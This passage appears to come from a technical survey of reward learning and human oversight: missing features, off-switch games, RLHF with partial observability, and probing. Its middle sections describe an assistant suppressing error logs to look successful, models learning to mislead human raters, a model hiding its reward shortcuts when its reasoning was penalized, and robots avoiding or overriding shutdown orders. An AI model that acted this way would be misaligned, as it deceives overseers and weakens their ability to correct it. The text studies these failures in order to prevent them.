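P(trajectory | w, β) is proportional to exp(β × R_w(trajectory)),

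where R_w is the reward under those weights. If some weights make the person's trajectory better than nearly all the alternatives, a high β fits best. If the trajectory looks mediocre under all weights, a low β fits best. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally probable whatever the weights, so the robot has no reason to change its beliefs about them. Doubling the weights and halving β would give the same probabilities, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable.

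They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The correct weights, with high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
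| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear preference among the weights, and very low β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that they cared about the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several possibilities from a single demonstration, but the correct weights from all 12 together |

The first two tests worked as intended. In the laptop test, the most probable β was about 100 for one good demonstration but only about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the correct weights.

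The table test shows that a low β does not always mean a feature is missing. Under the robot's formula, the best path goes straight down to the table and stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them but which the robot treated as a mistake. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose what to demonstrate.

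### When a familiar feature hides a missing one

In the third test, people again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from the new starting position, some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop. The robot could explain those paths almost perfectly by assuming that people wanted to protect the laptop, so it assigned a high β to the wrong explanation.

If someone then moved the laptop, the robot would have no reason to keep the cup away from the person. This is the same omitted-variable problem that arises in learning by comparison. Here, the method meant to detect a missing feature produces a high confidence estimate.

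More varied demonstrations helped. Some participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, which the laptop explanation could not account for. When the robot considered all 12 demonstrations, its confidence dropped, although it still slightly favoured the laptop explanation.

A robot that can express more rewards needs more varied data. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because a robot with a rich enough set of rewards may find one that explains almost any single demonstration. This complicates the advice to err on the side of extra features. Extra features make the robot more obedient by giving it more ways to make sense of an order, but they also make it harder to detect that something is still missing.

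In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) argues that an agent should keep a full probability distribution over possible rewards instead of settling on one. Dragan expects this to help with accidental correlations, but not with systematically biased feedback. Even for accidental correlations, it helps only if the distribution includes the right explanation, and the robot with no feature for distance to people lacks that explanation.

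### Learning less from a push

For physical corrections, the robot has to estimate β while it is moving. The method in the 2018 paper does this by asking whether a gentler push could have had the same effect on the features that the robot knows about:

β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here, u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose k is 7 and ‖u‖² is 10. Then β is 3.5 if ‖u*‖² is 9, and about 0.39 if ‖u*‖² is 1.

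Someone who wants the cup closer to the table can push it straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops slightly, most of her effort did not lower it, so she probably wanted something else. The robot therefore multiplies the usual change in its weights by the estimated probability that her push concerned a feature the robot represents. To calibrate this estimate, the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew.

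They then had 12 people correct a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its movements were closer to the desired ones with this method than with the standard rule (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two did not differ significantly. Participants reported less unintended learning with this method, but did not rate the robot significantly higher at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. These ratings are consistent with the method's purpose, which is only to keep the robot from learning the wrong lesson from a correction.

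Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification or, in some assistive tasks, ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring a correction preserves what the robot has already learned but may not protect the person. In the opening example, the arm would return to the path she was trying to push it away from.

A robot can also learn a new feature by asking. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes methods in which a person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot chooses what to ask about by looking for features that vary widely across demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations did not specify them well. It explains in words which features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations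 that address them. This works only if the robot can already measure those features.

### Orders to shut down

An order to shut down can be like the order for action B. Suppose shutting down scores zero on every visible feature and the robot always has two other actions with opposite features. Then shutting down is never strictly best, whatever the weights. If a person wants the robot to stop for a reason it cannot represent, their order never makes sense under the robot's model.

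Uncertainty about the reward can give an agent a reason to accept shutdown. In the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can act, switch itself off or wait for a person to decide. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6, and only the person knows which. Acting earns −1 on average, switching off earns 0, and waiting earns 2 on average because the person allows the action only when it is good.

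As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes, this result requires the robot to have well-calibrated uncertainty about its objective and to model the person's decisions as sufficiently rational. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself.

Carey describes a game in which a robot is uncertain about a person's values and can be wrongly sure of the formula that turns those values into rewards. A number θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, represents the person's values. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. In one robot out of ten, a programming mistake changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always prefers it to the safe one.

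The risky action loses 50 when θ is 1. A faulty robot meets that case in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person orders. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help. Although the faulty robot understands the order, it estimates that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so it continues.

Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The person orders the safe action first and orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This strategy earns 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works, it takes that route, and the average becomes negative again.

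Changing the reward for shutting down causes other problems. If the reward is large, even a working robot switches itself off and accomplishes nothing. If it equals the reward the robot expected from continuing, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would reduce its reward, but still avoids the switch when doing so would increase its reward even slightly.

Carey's examples use a sign error, but a missing feature can have the same effect. If the robot has no feature for the harm, it may value continuing above shutting down, no matter what it learns about the person's preferences. Carey recommends a small, verified shutdown module that the agent has no incentive to remove or avoid, and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

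### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even an agent with a correct reward may sometimes have reason to bypass its overseer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the person and the agent each have private information. In one example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

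| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without further communication, even though the assistant sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the person would have stopped if she had known.

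Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make deference less common. In another version of the example, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of her system's version. When she knows the full version number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking under the best plan. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person has fewer chances to stop the assistant.

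If the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always deferring. Partial communication does not guarantee this and may even reduce deference. These results assume that the agent and the person want the same outcome, the person is rational, asking does not lower the payoff, and the game lasts one round. Garber and colleagues also warn that the shared payoff may not capture everything the person wants, so the best policy in the game may still be undesirable.

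Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example in which asking has a cost. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way, but its operator cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Retrieving an item is worth −840 if there is one and +430 if there isn't, so she expects an average gain of

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49.

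She would therefore let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If they both understood a question to mean that the robot had found a hazard, she would stop it. In Tong's model, the robot cannot tell her directly what it has seen.

An agent may also not know what its overseer has observed. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if certain conditions hold, one of which is that the agent knows the overseer's observations. The proof does not cover an overseer who orders a shutdown because of something only she has seen.

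### Whether to obey an order that makes no sense

An order that an agent cannot explain may be a mistake, or it may have a good reason that the agent cannot represent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about agents that ignore shutdown orders they consider mistaken. Milli and colleagues think this behavior could be useful, while Carey considers it a flaw.

Comparing the harm from the two possible errors helps to decide whether the agent should obey a particular order. If stopping unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a justified order to stop does 100, obeying is better whenever q, the probability that the order is justified, is above 1/101, as in the ambulance example. The agent should therefore obey even if it thinks the order is almost certainly a mistake. An agent that lacks the relevant feature may also underestimate q, because it cannot think of the reason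 that would justify the order. This is a reason to decide in advance that the agent will obey such orders, instead of letting it judge each one.

The same argument can also favor refusing an order. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. If obeying a mistaken order does 100 times as much harm as refusing a justified one, the agent should obey only if q, the probability that the order is justified, is above 100/101. An agent that always obeys also loses all the benefit of correcting human mistakes, which is largest when the person is least reliable.

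Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models remain imperfect. Carey's proposal is compatible with this because it concerns only the shutdown mechanism and leaves the agent free to question other orders. Neither proposal removes the need to choose a safe way of stopping. A car that obeys a shutdown order by cutting its engine in the middle of a motorway may put its passengers in more danger than if it had first pulled over.

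## When the overseer cannot see the harm

The carer judges the feeding robot by a video that leaves out the floor, so the carer cannot see spilled food. Even if the robot has a spill sensor and encodes its readings perfectly, the carer's comparisons cannot teach it to avoid spilling when clean and messy deliveries look the same on the video.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a similar case from a 2017 experiment. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

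*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches an agent when its overseer cannot see the harm. The agent observes the whole state, while a single overseer with fixed values observes only part of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier studied a learner that lacks facts about its raters.

### What the overseer thinks happened

Write s for a trajectory and G(s) for its return, the total reward along it. The overseer receives only the observations o that the trajectory produces. From these the overseer forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory that could lie behind o, and values o at the expected return under that belief:

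V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), with the sum running over all trajectories s.

The overseer then chooses between two recordings using the formula of Jeon and colleagues, with V in place of the true return.

Standard RLHF treats the overseer's choice as if the overseer had seen the trajectories themselves, so it credits each trajectory with the value the overseer placed on its observations. If a trajectory always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns this value up to a constant. The agent then maximizes the average of this value, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs. J_obs measures how good the agent's behaviour looks to the overseer rather than how good it is, which is measured by the average true return, J.

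The two are equal if the overseer knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment. That is unrealistic, and such an overseer could give correct feedback without watching anything.

### Hiding an error message

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The overseer reads only the log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, so that the log records success or failure, or it can add a short command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same either way.

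Installing only the drivers has a return of 1. If the agent also tries to install CUDA, the total return is 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails and the failure is logged. A hidden failure has a return of −4 − r, where r is how much the overseer minds the concealment. Here r = 1, so the return is −5.

A log that mentions only the drivers has two explanations. Either the assistant stopped there, or CUDA failed and the assistant hid the error. If the overseer gives the second explanation probability p_H, the log is worth

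(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−5) = 1 − 6p_H.

A logged failure is worth −4, so a hidden one looks better whenever p_H, the overseer's probability that a missing message conceals a failure, is below 5/6, or about 83%. For any r, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r), so an overseer who minds concealment more needs less suspicion to make hiding a failure look worse than logging it.

The table gives average returns in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and p_H is 0.5. In the second, it installs one time in ten and p_H is 0.9.

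| After installing the drivers | Case 1: true return | Case 1: how it looks | Case 2: true return | Case 2: how it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. Raising p_H to 0.9 would prevent this, because hiding would then look worth only 3.3. But in the second case, the overseer's suspicion causes harm. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, and the overseer assumes that a failure was hidden. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, and to log the failure.

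Once the assistant always hides its errors, every log with only the drivers comes from a hidden failure. An overseer might learn this from experience and would then rate such a log at −5, but a reward model fitted to earlier comparisons would still rate it at −2.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory. The *overestimation error* is how much better the trajectory looks than it is, and the *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks. Each is zero when the other is positive. In the first case above, a hidden failure looks 3 points better than it is and happens half the time, so the average overestimation error is 1.5 points. In the second, stopping looks 5.4 points worse than it is.

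They then compare a policy with a reference policy:

- It shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher.
- It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. The definition requires only that the agent creates false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, not that it intends to deceive. Attempting the hopeless installation is overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to avoid looking bad. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

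Their central theorem takes a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and one that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a short piece of bookkeeping. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the first, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the second policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. If it has more overestimation, it shows deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If it has less underestimation, it shows overjustification, because its J is also lower.

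The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It applies to policies that are optimal under the objective RLHF would learn from unlimited comparisons, and it doesn't quantify the loss. If one policy is best by both measures, RLHF may find it. Direct preference optimization has the same problem because it relies on the same comparisons.

Both errors can occur together. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then install the package NumPy. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. A "verbose" setting records the success, but the overseer dislikes reading the long log. When the installation worked half the time and the overseer was 90% confident that no message meant success, RLHF taught the assistant to skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it. The overseer overestimated the assistant's return by 4.5 on average. When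 the overseer's confidence was 10%, the assistant installed NumPy with verbose logging.

Lang and colleagues also ran the two examples with many beliefs and penalties. The assistant's behaviour switched where the theory predicted in every CUDA case and in all but four of the NumPy cases.

### If the learner knows what the overseer believes

Part of the problem is that RLHF relies on the false assumption that the overseer saw everything. Suppose instead that the learner knows B, a matrix with a row for each possible observation sequence and a column for each trajectory. The overseer's comparisons then determine BG up to a constant. If some other function G′ satisfies BG′ = 0, adding it to G changes none of the overseer's choices.

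Not every G′ is possible, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. The functions that meet both conditions form what Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. They prove that the overseer's choices determine the return function up to a constant and this ambiguity, and that no learning method can narrow down the return function further without extra assumptions.

An invented matrix for the feeding robot shows how much depends on the rows. The carer's video again doesn't show the floor, but it has sound, and spilled food sometimes lands with an audible splat.

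| What the carer receives | Robot stood still | Fed without spilling | Fed and spilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot standing still | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoon at mouth, no splat | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spoon at mouth, splat | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Set the value of standing still to 0, and write a for feeding without a spill and b for feeding with one. If the carer's comparisons put the second recording at 6 and the third at −2, then

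0.8a + 0.2b = 6 and 0.4a + 0.6b = −2,

which gives a = 10 and b = −10. The ambiguity has vanished. The carer has never seen a spill, but the drop in their ratings as they grow more suspicious reveals how much they mind one.

If there is no sound and the carer always puts the chance of a spill at 0.2, only the first equation remains. Both a = 10, b = −10 and a = 0, b = 30 satisfy it. A robot that adopted the second pair would spill food on purpose and earn −10 each time instead of 10. Nothing in the feedback limits this loss, which depends only on how bad spills really are.

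The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. Successful installations produce the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so feedback determines only an average of the values of the two cases. A learner with a perfect model of the overseer could still assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed, and therefore hide every failure. In the NumPy example the ambiguity disappears, because the only function that would leave the comparisons unchanged is not a sum of rewards for individual states.

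Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated overseer in four settings, two for each example. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. A learner that took the overseer's belief into account found the best policy in three, but it still hid errors in the fourth, which was the first CUDA case above. An ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and they attribute that success to luck. They give another example in which a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than maximizing J_obs would.

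In practice the learner can know B only approximately. If there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in B leads to a proportionally small error in the return function, but the constant of proportionality depends on B and can be large when B is close to having an ambiguity. Suppose the learner assumes 0.35 and 0.65 in the last row of the table instead of 0.4 and 0.6. It infers 9.6 for feeding without a spill and −8.2 for feeding with one, so the robot would still learn not to spill. But if the splat barely affects the carer, the true entries might be 0.78 and 0.22, and the two recordings would be worth 6 and 5.6. A learner that is again off by 0.05, assuming 0.83 and 0.17, infers 3.3 for feeding without a spill and 16.7 for feeding with one.

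Real overseers do not hold probabilities over whole trajectories, and nobody could write down a matrix of them for a complex environment. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief as a list of features, each with the strength to which the overseer thinks it is present. The ambiguity disappears if the overseer's beliefs across all observations linearly span the combinations of features that can occur. The learner can use different features from the overseer's, as long as a linear map can translate them into the overseer's in a way that agrees with the overseer's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion.

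Designers can also let the overseer see more. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgments based on full observations, which are harder to obtain, with many easier ones based on partial observations. The overseer could also ask the agent what happened, if there were a reliable way to elicit the information it has.

### Everything in view, but too little time

An overseer may also form a wrong belief even when all the evidence is available. Someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof may still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with people who had only a few minutes for each judgment.

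Wen and colleagues trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, small by current standards. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. To train the first, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the second, so they rewarded it for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

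Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
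| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved, but their outputs looked better and people overestimated them more. This fits the definition of deceptive inflation, with the model before RLHF as the reference. In the first row, people did worse than chance.

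The judges took as much care over the later model's programs as over the earlier model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the later model's programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed all of the three to five tests that a judge had written. On the questions, the later model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

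Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The experiment does not isolate the effect of time pressure on training, because the raters behind the first reward model had no time limit. The limits of three and ten minutes applied only to the people who judged the results.

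### Close in value, or hard to check

When overseers are short of time, they may overlook a difference instead of forming a definite false belief about it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log odds of a choice as

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the overseer would find after careful thought, β is how much attention this particular comparison gets, and η covers habits such as favouring the first option or a familiar format. Log odds near zero can mean that two answers are about equally good. They can also mean that one is much better but the reason is hard to spot. Bradley-Terry training treats both as a small difference in reward.

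Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority picks the better option in every pair. Suppose A is a long, correct answer, B is a short answer with a mistake, and C is a copy of B with a second, obvious mistake. People find it hard to compare A with the short answers, so they choose A over each of them only 55% of the time. They easily see that B is better than C, and choose B 73% of the time. A's average share against the other two is then 55%, and B's is 59%. If each pair comes up equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by this average, known as the Borda count, and so puts B first. Xing proves that a richer reward model or more data of the same kind cannot solve the general problem, because the comparisons don't reveal attention and value separately.

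Lower attention also makes labels less informative. The number of labels needed to tell which of two options is better grows as 1 / (β²Δ²), so an overseer with a tenth of the attention must supply about 100 times as many. At β = 0, as with the carer and the silent video, the labels contain no information about the difference between the options.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena votes. If a single set of scores explained the votes, the log odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero for any three models. In the votes, these sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. Uneven attention could explain this, but so could differences in taste among raters. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgments, some people's choices were six times as sensitive as others' to the same differences. Response times in that dataset also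 gave information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. Recording how long overseers take might therefore help separate close comparisons from difficult ones.

### Penalizing what the overseer can read

Lang and colleagues assume that the overseer's observations depend only on the state of the environment. But a language model agent often writes part of what its overseer reads. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can check that reasoning for signs that the model is taking a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended.

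Penalizing those signs can remove them without removing the shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, which would have looked like a large improvement to a developer who tracked only the reasoning. Over the same run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

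In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The CUDA assistant faced the same incentive, since a failure that its overseer could read about counted against it more than one that left no message. Dragan and Popa cite the affected run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

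## Testing whether a model encodes a feature

Watching a feeding robot tip a full spoon cannot reveal whether it encodes food, but a probe fitted to its internal values can help. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect camera images, say 2,000 of them, and have a person label each one "food" or "no food".
2. Run the robot's network on every image without changing the network, and record its internal values h at one layer.
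3. On 1,500 of the images, fit weights w and an offset b so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is close to 1 when there is food and close to 0 when there is none.
4. Check how well this formula predicts the labels of the other 500 images.

This probe is *linear* because it uses only a weighted sum of the internal values. For language models, researchers often record the values at the last token (a word or part of one). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example (0.5 for guessing).

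The fourth step is essential because a probe can have more parameters than training examples. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), each probe had 2,049 parameters and 64 training examples, so it could have fitted almost any labels. For the robot, the 500 test images should also come from different meals than the training images, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

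### Scoring a whole representation

A probe tests one feature at a time. To score a representation on everything the overseer cares about, Bobu and colleagues combine the two requirements described earlier, a small recovery error and few dimensions:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × (number of values in φ_R).

Here λ sets the penalty for size. Each column of weights in the linear map F amounts to a linear probe for one of the human's features.

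Suppose the human's features are "spoon at mouth" and "food on spoon", each coded as 1 if true and −1 if false, and consider the four possible combinations. The robot has one internal value, which is 2 when the spoon is at the mouth and −2 otherwise. Halving this value recovers the first feature exactly. It doesn't help predict the second, because the spoon has food on it in half the cases at either value. The best linear prediction for food is therefore always 0, which gives a squared error of 1 in each of the four cases.

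| Robot's internal values | Error for "spoon at mouth" | Error for "food on spoon" | Alignment if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0 | 4 | −4.5 |
| Position and food | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Position, food and plate colour | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The score depends on units, since measuring food in grams would change the error for food. It also requires labels for every feature in the human's representation, so a feature that nobody thought to label can't lower the score.

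Bobu and colleagues describe one comparison that used a similar error measure. When a person taught a robot its features one at a time, the error was a third of that for raw observations. This advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

### Comparing a probe with the raw input

If the probe predicts food correctly 95% of the time, the information is available in that layer, but the arm may not use it.

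The network may also have contributed nothing. It computes its internal values from its observations, so they cannot contain more information about food than the observations do:

I(φ(o); food) ≤ I(o; food),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A sufficiently powerful probe would do at least as well on the raw pixels. What the network *can* do is make the information easier to extract, so researchers need to compare the probe with an equally simple one trained on the raw input.

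For text, the usual baseline is a classifier that uses only which words occur. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes one that uses word counts, with more weight on rare words, in place of the model's internal values. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common answer.

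How much the internal values add depends on the feature. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using only word counts reached an AUC of 0.90 for toxic language. For sentiment it reached only 0.83, while a classifier using internal values reached 0.97, because word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) cites a critique reporting that classifiers based on short word sequences detected malicious prompts about as well as probes did.

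If the probe only matches the baseline, it gives no evidence that the network did more than pass the words along, though the network may still encode the feature. The comparison also needs care when a feature depends on background knowledge. For example, a prompt that names a city determines the country. A word-count classifier has to learn which country each city is in from the probe's labels, while the network may have learned it in its own training.

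### Ruling out a probe that learned the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's success comes from the representation or from the probe's capacity to learn. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 options, from the internal values of the language model ELMo. They also made a control task by giving each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag.

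A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

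*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Researchers still use control tasks, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

Researchers now adapt the random labels to whatever shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for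 another.

Another approach is to measure how hard it is for a probe to extract the feature. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) does this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the model's internal values. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending that label takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, compared with one bit at a probability of 0.5. In the "online" version, the sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next batch, and then retrain it. The code is therefore short if the probe can learn the feature from a few examples.

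On ELMo's first layer, a two-layer probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits and encoding the random ones took 515. Without any learning, the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their code was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Code length comes closer than accuracy to measuring what matters to an overseer who can provide only a few labels.

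### Separating a feature from its companions

A selective probe can still rely on the wrong feature. If the robot always moves more slowly with a full spoon, a probe trained to detect food may detect speed instead. Random labels won't reveal this, because they break the link with both speed and food.

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in the feature and as little else as possible, such as two images of the same arm in the same position, one with soup on the spoon and one without. For text, Reblitz-Richardson used 240 pairs, each with a moral and a neutral sentence matched for length, structure and topic. A language model generated 1,200 candidate pairs, and automatic checks filtered them. Probes trained on similar pairs about moral dilemmas averaged 94.2% accuracy. Refitting a probe on random resamples of its examples shows whether its direction is stable. Reblitz-Richardson counted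 a direction as stable if the refitted directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original, where 1 means identical.

Researchers can also train a probe on ordinary data and test it on examples where the usual clues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this with probes that classify the capabilities a query requires along three dimensions. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes got all three dimensions right 60.5% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three classifiers that used only the text. Cues in the wording therefore don't explain all of the probes' success.

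### Deleting and swapping a feature

To find out whether behaviour depends on a feature, researchers change the internal values while the network is running. A common method deletes the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·w)w,

where w has length 1. If the arm moves differently afterwards, the researchers conclude that it was using food. If it moves as before, they conclude that it was not.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion may leave the information in place. Suppose a network stores food twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still recover food perfectly. If the arm relies on the first copy, its behaviour breaks even though the information is still there. If it relies on the second, its behaviour stays the same, even though it depends on food.

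Jiang studied networks that track a property of a sequence as they process it, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After deleting the direction a probe used to read that property, Jiang fitted a new probe, which recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In one network, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 with the new probe.

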